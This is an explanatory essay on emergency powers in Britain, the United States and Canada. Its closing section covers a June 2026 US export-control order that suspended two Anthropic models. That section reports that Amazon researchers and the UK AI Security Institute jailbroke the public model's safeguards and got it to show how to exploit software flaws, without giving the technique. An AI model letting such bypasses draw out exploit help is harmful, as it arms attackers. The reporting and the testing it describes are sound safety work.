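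The courts did even less to protect detainees. Robert Liversidge, an air force intelligence officer whom Anderson had detained for "hostile associations", sued for false imprisonment and asked for the grounds. In November 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the home secretary did not have to give any and needed only to believe honestly that he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented. The ruling meant that the "reasonable cause" wording MPs had won two years earlier gave detainees almost no protection in court. Judges overturned only one of the war's 1,847 detention orders, against a former fascist organiser, Charles Budd, and the police arrested him again less than two weeks later.

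The number of detainees fell steadily from the end of 1940, and only 11 were left when the war in Europe ended. Anderson, who had moved to another cabinet post, expected that the government would have to withdraw the most drastic regulations early in the transition to peace. In the Lord President of the Council's *Review of War Legislation* (1943), he used 18B as an example of a rule affecting liberty. The less drastic rules lasted much longer than the one-year limit set in 1939. According to Fandom's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, a wiki page, Parliament repealed the Act in March 1959 and the last Defence Regulations expired at the end of 1964.

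### The Plan D files and the Defense Resources Act

American officials kept draft bills as well as PEADs. In December 1982, a government working group described two main collections in a survey of the economic powers a president would have in a national emergency. The survey is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2026), a partly declassified folder.

Federal Emergency Plan D was for a nuclear attack, and in May 1980 it contained 22 PEADs for use just before or after one. A separate file, "Other than Plan D", was for a conventional war or another national emergency. The Office of Emergency Preparedness compiled it in 1972, and FEMA later took it over. The working group compared it to a recipe book because it offered a selection of draft statutes, regulations and orders without advice on when to use them. It reportedly included a declaration of war with blanks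 to fill in, and a bill to waive interest on late income tax for people from cities destroyed by nuclear attack.

Both files contained bills as well as orders, and even Plan D included a draft joint resolution for Congress. The Treasury kept another 23 drafts, including emergency banking rules and a bill to raise the limit on government debt.

The most ambitious bill in "Other than Plan D" was the November 1972 draft of the Defense Resources Act. It would have let a president "act immediately to mobilize fully the Nation's resources". Its titles covered seizure of industrial plants, price and wage controls, consumer rationing, and censorship of communications entering or leaving the country.

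Officials needed a bill because no existing law authorized these controls. The last statute allowing general controls on prices, wages and rents had expired in April 1974. Congress had made clear when it passed the Defense Production Act that the act did not cover rationing ordinary consumer goods in shops. After the steel seizure case, the working group doubted that a president could impose such controls alone unless the country was at war or under attack.

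A president could have used the Defense Resources Act without declaring a national emergency. The draft was four years older than the National Emergencies Act, and that law's requirement to renew emergencies every year would probably not have applied. Any time limit would have had to be in the bill itself.

The file also had draft executive orders that a president could have signed as soon as Congress passed the bill. They would have created an Office of Defense Resources, a Defense Resources Board and an Economic Stabilization Agency. Finding enough staff would have taken longer. According to an October 1983 policy paper in another folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, economic controls had required 60,000 paid staff in the Second World War and 17,000 in the Korean War, when there was no consumer rationing.

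The same paper warned that Congress might take too long to debate emergency tax bills and might not pass them at all. An income tax surcharge in the 1960s had taken more than 18 months to pass. A bill drafted in advance would not have shortened that delay much, because it came from disagreement over who should pay.

Members of Congress saw the Defense Resources Act before any crisis. On 2 March 1983, Reagan administration officials presented it at the House Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization's *Briefing on the Defense Production Act of 1950*. A briefing is a weak form of review, since the subcommittee did not have to vote or propose amendments. There is no public sign that its members changed the draft.

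The executive branch kept working on the bill afterwards. By January 1984 the working group had prepared amendments, including a new version of Title XI on emergency federal financing. These were part of the group's own planning schedule, and it classified them as confidential. Members who had attended the briefing therefore probably did not know what was in the revised bill they would have been asked to approve. Archivists still withhold parts of Title XI.

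Congress never enacted the Defense Resources Act, and its present status is unclear. If a president had submitted it to Congress during a war, members could still have amended or rejected it, but possibly under great pressure. In September 1942 Franklin Roosevelt told Congress to amend the wartime price control law to his satisfaction or he would use his own constitutional powers to change it, and Congress did as he asked.

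### The gasoline rationing plan

The standby gasoline rationing plan had by far the most open review. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975 required the executive branch to write the plan, two years after an Arab oil embargo left American drivers queuing for fuel. Both chambers of Congress had to approve it, so either could block it alone, much as with a legislative veto. The House did so in May 1979.

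Much of the argument was about how much drivers in each state should get. An equal ration for every vehicle would have been hard on people in states where driving distances were long, while a larger ration for those states would have seemed unfair elsewhere. Drafting the plan in advance exposed this conflict but did not make it easier to settle. In an actual shortage, a president might have got a plan through Congress more quickly, because members would have had less time to work out who would lose.

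When the House voted, the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil supplies and long lines were forming at filling stations in California. Congress responded in November 1979 with the Emergency Energy Conservation Act, which allowed the next plan to take effect unless Congress rejected it.

The Energy Department revised its next version after public comments and hearings. That version received far more outside review than the British drafts or the Defense Resources Act.

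When the plan reached Congress in the summer of 1980, it survived in the House by four votes. Three switched votes would have made the House reject it, but under the new procedure the plan would still have stood unless the Senate rejected it too. Support had clearly grown since 1979, but it is harder to tell how much of that came from the better text, because members also knew that the House could no longer block the plan alone.

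The plan normally required a shortage of at least 20 percent before rationing could start. This limit protected drivers from a president who might ration too readily. But the 1979 shortage, which caused the gas lines that had pushed Congress to act, was well below 20 percent and would not have been enough to start rationing.

British officials had spent far longer on their drafts than Congress and the executive branch spent on rationing, but they worked in private, where disagreement could not leave ministers without a text when war came. Congress had no approved rationing plan during the 1979 shortage. This probably did little harm, because the shortage was too mild for rationing under the rules Congress later chose. In a more severe shortage, the delay could have done a great deal of harm.

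Ronald Reagan ended federal price controls on oil and gasoline in January 1981, and no president ever used the plan. In March 1982 Congress sent him a bill that would have given presidents new standby powers to control oil prices and allocate supplies in a shortage. Reagan vetoed it, saying he neither wanted nor needed them.

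## Emergency statutes in Britain and Canada

Canada in 1988 and Britain in 2004 passed general emergency laws in peacetime, when legislators had time to argue about safeguards. Both laws define "emergency", unlike the American National Emergencies Act. Both also require legislators to vote soon after a government starts using the powers. No British government has used the 2004 law's emergency powers. Canada's government used the 1988 law once, in February 2022, and two courts have since ruled that it acted unlawfully.

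### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the British government make emergency regulations that take effect as law immediately. It replaced a 1920 statute under which governments declared twelve emergencies, all during industrial disputes. They declared the last one in 1973.

An emergency under the 2004 Act is one of three things:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or one of its nations or regions
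- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

Damage to human welfare covers death, illness, injury, homelessness and damage to property. It also covers disruption to transport, communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Ministers can change which kinds of disruption count, but only if both Houses of Parliament approve the change first. The event can happen abroad. A long failure of the payments system would therefore qualify, as would a foreign nuclear accident whose fallout reached Britain.

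The definition is broad, but the government must also meet three conditions. An emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur. Emergency regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need for them must be urgent. Even if an existing law may cover the problem, the regulations can still count as necessary if using that law would risk serious delay, if ministers cannot find out in time whether it applies, or if it might not be effective enough.

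The regulations normally take the form of an Order in Council. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations alone. The regulations must open with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the measures are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. The person making the regulations only has to be "satisfied" that the statement is true.

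Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban travel, public meetings and "other specified activities", order people to leave a place or go to one, and require a person or organisation to carry out particular functions. They can suspend or amend other Acts and provide for the use of the armed forces.

British emergency regulations can also provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property, "with or without compensation". This power is much broader than the power of confiscation in the American IEEPA. A minister could confiscate a British company's fuel or machinery because of a flood. The minister would have to be satisfied that this was proportionate, and refusing to pay would be hard to reconcile with the right to property in human rights law.

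The Act also bars regulations from conscripting people into military service, banning strikes, changing criminal procedure, or amending Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act. Regulations can create offences only for disobeying or obstructing the emergency rules, punishable by at most three months in prison. For human rights purposes they count as secondary legislation, even when they amend an Act of Parliament. A court can therefore strike them down for violating human rights, which it cannot do to an Act.

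A minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, whereas under the 1939 Act regulations stayed in force unless a House annulled them. The Houses can also amend or cancel the regulations if they both agree. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days. The government can then make new ones, but both Houses must approve those too.

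If Parliament is not sitting and is not due back within five days, it must be recalled within that time. This rule covers adjournments and the period between sessions, but the Act has no similar rule for a Parliament dissolved before an election. Ministers noticed the same gap in 2011 when they planned for longer detention of terrorist suspects. ObiterJ (2020), in *Civil Contingencies Act*, a legal blog, points out that the Act also does not deal with a situation in which members physically cannot meet, as might have happened in the pandemic.

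The safeguards for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are weaker. A minister must consult their governments before making regulations that affect them, but can skip this if the matter is urgent. Regulations made without consultation are still valid.

### Why ministers chose other laws in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened death and illness on a huge scale, so it easily met the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But in March 2020 the government instead locked down England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and asked Parliament for further powers in a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020.

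According to Civil Service World's *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, was asked about this choice and replied that ministers had known about the problem early enough that it might not qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. He added that a government with time to pass new legislation should do so. The government also insisted that its use of the Act could have been challenged in court. A Commons committee said in a UK Parliament report that it was not convinced these obstacles ruled out using the Act.

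Rees-Mogg's answer was weak as an argument about the definition, because nothing in the Act requires an emergency to be unexpected. It was stronger as an argument about the three conditions, because it is hard to describe emergency regulations as necessary if another law would work without delay. Parliament was sitting, and it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week. The 1984 Act already let ministers restrict people's movements to control a disease, and in December 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed that it was broad enough for a national lockdown.

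But in March 2020 nobody could be sure how a court would read the 1984 Act. The 2004 Act allows for such uncertainty by letting ministers act when they cannot find out in time whether an existing law applies. Ministers would have had a reasonable defence if someone had sued over its use.

According to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, the Cabinet Office had also advised using the Act only as a last resort and only in the most serious of three categories of emergency. Its examples were major natural disasters and an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl. This guidance helps explain why no government used the Act for ordinary floods or fuel shortages. It is a poor explanation for why the government did not use it in 2020, when the danger was at least as great as in the examples.

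The choice of law greatly affected how soon Parliament had to vote on the lockdown. Ministers made the main lockdown regulations for England on 26 March, just after Parliament had risen for Easter. As ObiterJ notes, approval under the 1984 Act can wait until an adjourned House returns, and the Commons did not debate the regulations until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, both Houses would have had to meet within five days, and the regulations would have lapsed unless both Houses approved them within a week of receiving them.

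The Coronavirus Act was also looser than the 2004 Act. As first drafted, its powers would have lasted two years, which Sinclair contrasts with the frequent renewals under the 2004 Act. In an article excerpted by History & Policy (2020), Andrew Blick and Clive Walker accused the government of evading important safeguards and adopting much weaker ones. One of the weaker safeguards was a report every two months in which a minister declared that the status of the powers was "appropriate", without stated criteria. Moosavian and co-authors concluded that the emergency code best designed for the purpose had been used least, for reasons that "should not be tolerated".

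The timing is consistent with ministers choosing laws with weaker safeguards to escape scrutiny, but it does not prove that motive. They could honestly have regarded the Act as unworkable, because monthly renewals through a pandemic that lasted more than a year would have taken a great deal of parliamentary time, and each new set of regulations would have given opponents something new to challenge. Even then, ministers would have been avoiding the Act because of its safeguards.

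Declaring an emergency also has political drawbacks. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) explains why Britain did not declare one, citing the difficulty of defining an emergency and the problems any government would face after a declaration.

The Act may change soon, as a review is due in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026) asked people who work in emergency planning for their views by 5 October 2026 to inform that review. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, also considers existing and future legislation.

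### How Canada replaced the War Measures Act

Canada's earlier law, the War Measures Act of 1914, had almost no safeguards. A cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended", existed, so no court could question whether it did. Governments used the law in both world wars, including against Canadians of Japanese descent. They used it again in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants and released most of them without charge.

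Parliament replaced it with the Emergencies Act in 1988. Éducaloi's *The Emergencies Act Explained* lists four kinds of emergency, and each has its own powers and its own expiry date:

| Kind of emergency | Example | Expires, unless Parliament agrees to continue it, after |
|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | A flood or an epidemic | 90 days |
| Public order | Riots | 30 days |
| International | A crisis caused by another country's threats or use of force | 60 days |
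| War | An armed conflict involving Canada or its allies | 120 days |

Canada's *Emergencies Act* defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation. The situation must either seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety on a scale beyond the capacity or authority of a province, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. In both cases, it must also be one that cannot be dealt with effectively under any other Canadian law.

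A public order emergency must also arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase taken from the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. These threats include espionage, sabotage, and using or threatening serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose, but not lawful protest.

The government's original bill would have let the cabinet declare an emergency whenever it was "of the opinion" that one existed. After hearings, ministers changed about 20 provisions to require "reasonable grounds". Perrin Beatty, the minister responsible, told a committee in February 1988 that the change would let people take the government to court. Similar wording in Britain's Regulation 18B had given detainees almost no protection, but Canadian judges could later rely on Beatty's explanation.

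The cabinet must consult the affected provinces. When the emergency is confined to one province, the cabinet can act only if that province reports that it cannot cope.

The Canadian government must give both Houses its reasons for declaring an emergency and ask them to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days of making it. If either House votes no, the emergency ends. After confirmation, 20 members of the Commons or 10 senators can still force a debate on ending it.

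The Act also requires a committee of both Houses to examine how the government uses the powers, and a public inquiry to follow every emergency. Neither review can reverse what the government did, although either can embarrass it.

### The emergency of February 2022

Canada has used the Act only once, after a protest by truck drivers. In January 2022 it began requiring truckers entering the country to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A convoy left British Columbia on 22 January and reached Ottawa six days later, with hundreds of vehicles and thousands of people. Protesters blocked the streets around Parliament, sounded their horns and refused to leave until governments dropped all pandemic restrictions. Others blocked border crossings, including a road at Coutts, Alberta, and the Ambassador Bridge at Windsor, the busiest crossing to the United States.

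The Ottawa police were outnumbered. On 2 February their chief remarked that there might not be a policing solution. Ontario declared its own emergency on 11 February, and police cleared the Ambassador Bridge two days later. On the 13th the federal cabinet left the decision on using the Emergencies Act to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) gives a detailed chronology of what followed:

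- **14 February.** Ministers consulted the provinces in the morning, and most thought the Act unnecessary. At Coutts, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, arrested 11 people and seized 14 firearms. Prosecutors charged four of them with conspiracy to commit murder. The governor general then declared a public order emergency on Trudeau's recommendation.
- **15 February.** The cabinet issued two sets of emergency rules, one on protests and one on money. The Coutts crossing reopened.
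- **16 February.** Police cleared the blockade at Emerson in Manitoba. The government gave both Houses its written reasons and asked the Commons to confirm the emergency.
- **17 to 21 February.** Police in Ottawa arrested 196 people, charged 110 of them and removed 115 vehicles.
- **21 February.** The Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau's Liberals did not have a majority and relied on the New Democrats.
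- **22 February.** The motion went to the Senate. By then the RCMP was telling banks that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part.
- **23 February.** The government ended the emergency before the Senate had voted.

The rules on protests banned gatherings likely to lead to a breach of the peace in certain ways, such as by seriously disrupting trade. They also banned travelling to such a gathering or giving money or goods to support it, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Officials could require tow-truck operators to help remove vehicles, for reasonable pay.

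The other order required banks, insurers and fundraising sites to freeze, without a court order, the property of anyone taking part and to report it to the RCMP or CSIS. The RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions temporarily froze about 257 accounts.

The power to freeze bank accounts took effect within a day of the declaration, and the Commons voted a week after it. By then police had largely cleared Ottawa, so members were mostly deciding whether the government should keep powers it had almost finished using. A no vote would still have ended the emergency at once and embarrassed the government, but it would have come too late for the people whose accounts were already frozen.

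### The Rouleau inquiry

In April 2022 the government appointed Paul Rouleau, an Ontario judge, to lead the inquiry that the Act required. The inquiry heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers and obtained advice that cabinets normally keep secret. On 17 February 2023 Rouleau concluded that the government had met the threshold for declaring an emergency.

He reached this conclusion with some reluctance and did not find the factual basis for it overwhelming. He accepted that the cabinet could rely on information from outside CSIS and could reasonably fear that the situation would turn violent. He observed that reasonable people could disagree about open-ended terms such as "threat" and "serious". He also blamed police failures and poor cooperation between governments for letting a protest grow into a crisis. He recommended removing the CSIS definition from the Emergencies Act.

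### The courts disagree

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Canadian Constitution Foundation and several protesters went to court while the emergency was still in force. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency and that the declaration was unlawful. On 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with him.

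Much of the case was about what "threats to the security of Canada" means. The government argued that the phrase should be read more loosely for the cabinet than for CSIS because the two have different jobs. The judges replied that emergency powers intrude on people's lives far more than an intelligence agency's powers do, so if anything the test should be stricter. They also decided that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm.

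The government argued that blocking a vital bridge was as dangerous as physically damaging it, and so amounted to serious violence against property. This is the hardest part of the case, because a long blockade can do more economic harm than a small explosion. The judges thought the argument would let governments use emergency powers against any protest that blocked a pipeline or a railway. If Parliament wanted the Act to cover economic harm, it could amend the definition.

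The judges then considered the evidence of violence. Coutts was the only clear case, and police had dealt with it before the declaration. CSIS had assessed that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada. That assessment did not bind the cabinet, but a senior official asked for another one on 14 February, and the government declared the emergency without waiting for it. The final advice to Trudeau was that the legal test was met, "though this conclusion may be vulnerable to challenge".

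The government also had to show that no other law would work. It argued that ordinary criminal law was better suited to dispersing a crowd than to preventing new blockades, and that using force might have led to clashes. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that a cabinet in a crisis cannot check every statute. But it found that Ottawa had been short of police officers, not legal powers, and the emergency rules supplied no more officers. Ontario could have sent provincial police. The judges agreed that the emergency rules had been useful, but usefulness alone does not satisfy the Act.

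They were also troubled by how the cabinet had treated the provinces. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland seemed to support the declaration, and the government's written reasons did not address the other provinces' objections.

The rules also violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on gatherings criminalised protesters whether or not they were breaching the peace, according to *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal's summary of the ruling. The financial order made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant or any specific procedure, which was an unreasonable search.

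The government's main complaint is that the judges used hindsight. Mosley lent this complaint some support by writing that he had first leaned towards finding the decision reasonable, and that he might have agreed to use the Act if he had been at the cabinet table. The appeal judges answered that this only showed that judges in the same position would sometimes make mistakes too.

Most of the evidence the judges relied on did exist on 14 February, but some ministers may never have heard one important part of it. The head of the RCMP had written in an email that the police had not yet exhausted their existing powers. The judges treated this as advice to the cabinet, but she had sent it to a minister's chief of staff, and she testified that she had been unable to present her view at the main ministerial meeting on 13 February. If ministers did not know her view, their belief would be more understandable,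 but they would also have declared an emergency without hearing from the head of the federal police on whether it was needed.

The court had this email, and much of the evidence about CSIS, because of the inquiry. The government tried to keep the inquiry's documents out of the case. It argued that the governor general, acting on advice, was the legal decision-maker, so papers that only the cabinet had seen were irrelevant. The judges rejected this because the governor general has no real choice in the matter. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a blog post by a lawyer who had assisted one of the challengers, called their approach "a welcome dose of constitutional realism". The inquiry's evidence therefore helped the challengers win, although Rouleau had sided with the government.

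Rouleau and the judges disagreed more about how much freedom the Act gives a cabinet to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves. They shared some doubts about the definition. Mosley sympathized with the view that a test written to restrain an intelligence agency is ill-suited to emergencies, but he thought only Parliament could change it.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal in the case, along with cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026). In its written request for a hearing, quoted in The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the government argued that the lower courts had imposed their own view of what was reasonable. It accepted that emergency measures should be a last resort, but said governments should not have to keep them for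 "the most dire and extreme circumstances".

The challengers reply that legal limits matter most in a crisis. A CCLA director, quoted in JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), said that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break" in urgent circumstances. The appeal court's reading fits the Act's text better, since Parliament deliberately replaced a test based on the government's opinion with one that courts could apply. The Supreme Court could still decide that the judges should have deferred more to ministers in a fast-moving situation.

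### Whether safeguards push governments to other laws

Britain's experience suggests that strict safeguards can push a government towards other statutes, partly because of how the emergency laws are written. The British Act requires new rules to be necessary, and the Canadian one requires that no other law be effective, so a government that takes these tests seriously has to look for another law first. Neither test depends on whether that other law has good safeguards. In 2020, British ministers could follow the principle of last resort and still impose a national lockdown that the Commons did not debate until more than five weeks later.

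A government that uses another law instead of an emergency statute is not always avoiding scrutiny. In April 2020, Canada's government asked the provinces about using the Emergencies Act against the pandemic, and the premiers opposed it. The provinces relied on their own health and emergency laws instead, which left decisions with the governments that normally run hospitals and schools. For the 2022 protests in Ottawa, the judges had in mind ordinary criminal law, enforced by more police. That would have kept the usual protections for protesters, including criminal courts and warrants.

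A government can also make its emergency powers permanent. In April 2022 Ontario passed a law against blocking border crossings. It lets police remove vehicles and suspend driving licences without a declared emergency. These powers are much narrower than the federal emergency powers, but they do not expire after 30 days.

The Canadian safeguards made the government more accountable for its use of emergency powers, though mostly afterwards. Canadians learned within a year what CSIS and the police had told the government. Judges also examined the emergency declaration itself, whereas the US Supreme Court did not examine the one in the tariff case.

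The safeguards in Canada's Emergencies Act did not stop the government from freezing accounts that the courts later said it had no power to freeze. The first ruling took almost two years, and the final one could come about five years after the emergency. The rulings' main practical effect will be on the next cabinet that considers using the Act. That cabinet might decide against using the powers when they are unnecessary, as Parliament intended in 1988, or it might hesitate in a real crisis because its lawyers fear losing in court.

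Legislators could give governments less reason to avoid a strict law by applying its safeguards to the most intrusive measures under any statute. British ministers would have gained much less by choosing the 1984 Act if any order confining a whole population lapsed after seven days unless Parliament voted to keep it. The rule would need an exception for ordinary local measures, such as isolating one infected household, and members would need a way to vote when they could not safely meet. The House of Commons began letting members take part by video in April 2020 and held its first remote votes that May.

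## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government wanted to stop people using two AI models but had no law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send or reveal to foreigners. It told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and service returned the next day.

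### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

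Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. But according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, Jassy telephoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, specifically to report it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) checked the finding before the government acted.

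The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

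The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled the models that night. If Fortune's date for Jassy's call is right, the government issued the binding order about a day after a passing remark.

### Why using a model might count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

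These rules cover knowledge as well as objects. An engineer in California could show a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague, who could then take that knowledge home. The regulations therefore treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

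BIS can require one company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department can use this standby power when it finds a risk, without the president declaring an emergency.

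The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited two provisions in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

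Ordinary use of a model probably falls outside both provisions. Someone using Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's source code or weights (the numbers that make it work). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Those opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already applied.

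The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to look more like a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to an awkward precedent for this argument in the regulations, which do not treat sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though an expert can often reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

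Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the narrower theory that some individual answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would justify making Anthropic block those answers. It would justify cutting off all foreigners only if the company's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

The order's breadth is also hard to justify. Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict access to the models for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for this, though they accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign spies.

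The government therefore had a good argument for controlling the weights and a much weaker one for controlling all use. In the tariff case in February, the Supreme Court had refused to read "regulate" in IEEPA broadly, and judges might have read "release" just as narrowly. But Anthropic had to decide within hours, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Few companies would risk prosecution to test a legal theory, so the government could get the models shut down even with a weak argument.

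### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick cited the risk of military-intelligence use but gave no supporting facts, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, in a post reproduced by the blogger thezvi. Sacks wrote that a credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks added that Anthropic had presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and that only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos.

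Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. The company said it had seen the jailbreak reveal only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling a model over one like this would halt new releases across the industry. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had ever refused to fix anything.

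The letter did not specify a fix, so it does not settle whether officials asked the developer to block one known technique or to guarantee that nobody would find another. A developer can usually block a known technique, so refusing to do that would have been hard to defend, but no company could have given such a guarantee.

Anthropic's later tests supported its view of this jailbreak. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published no tests that contradict it.

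Officials may have worried more about what someone would find next. The blogger observed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported progress towards a universal one, which would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. This was a reasonable cause for concern, but Anthropic had disclosed it in documents published with the model, so it does not explain why the government reportedly approved the release and then reversed itself within three days.

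Some observers suspected retaliation. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the June order as proof that cutting ties had been right. Sacks denied any connection. The government also asked OpenAI to release its next models to a small group of partners first, and OpenAI did so on 26 June. This makes it less likely that officials were concerned only with Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

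### Who lost access

The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the supposed threat. American customers lost both models although nobody had restricted their access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost them too. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been best placed to fix the safeguards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, since the models also help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

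Nationality was a poor guide to who might misuse the models. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. The order stopped the criminal only because Anthropic could not sort users this way.

Tech Policy Press attributes part of the problem to the design of export law, which covers the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. A chip exporter can check a buyer before shipping an order, but an AI developer may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for business clients, advised companies to trace every internal tool that might automatically send requests to the models, because a foreign employee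 could be using a model without knowing it.

With some notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for American organisations that could vouch for their staff. The government allowed something similar, but only after two weeks.

### Checks on the order

The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but not what it would have to show to get one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but they do not have to formally approve "is informed" letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review.

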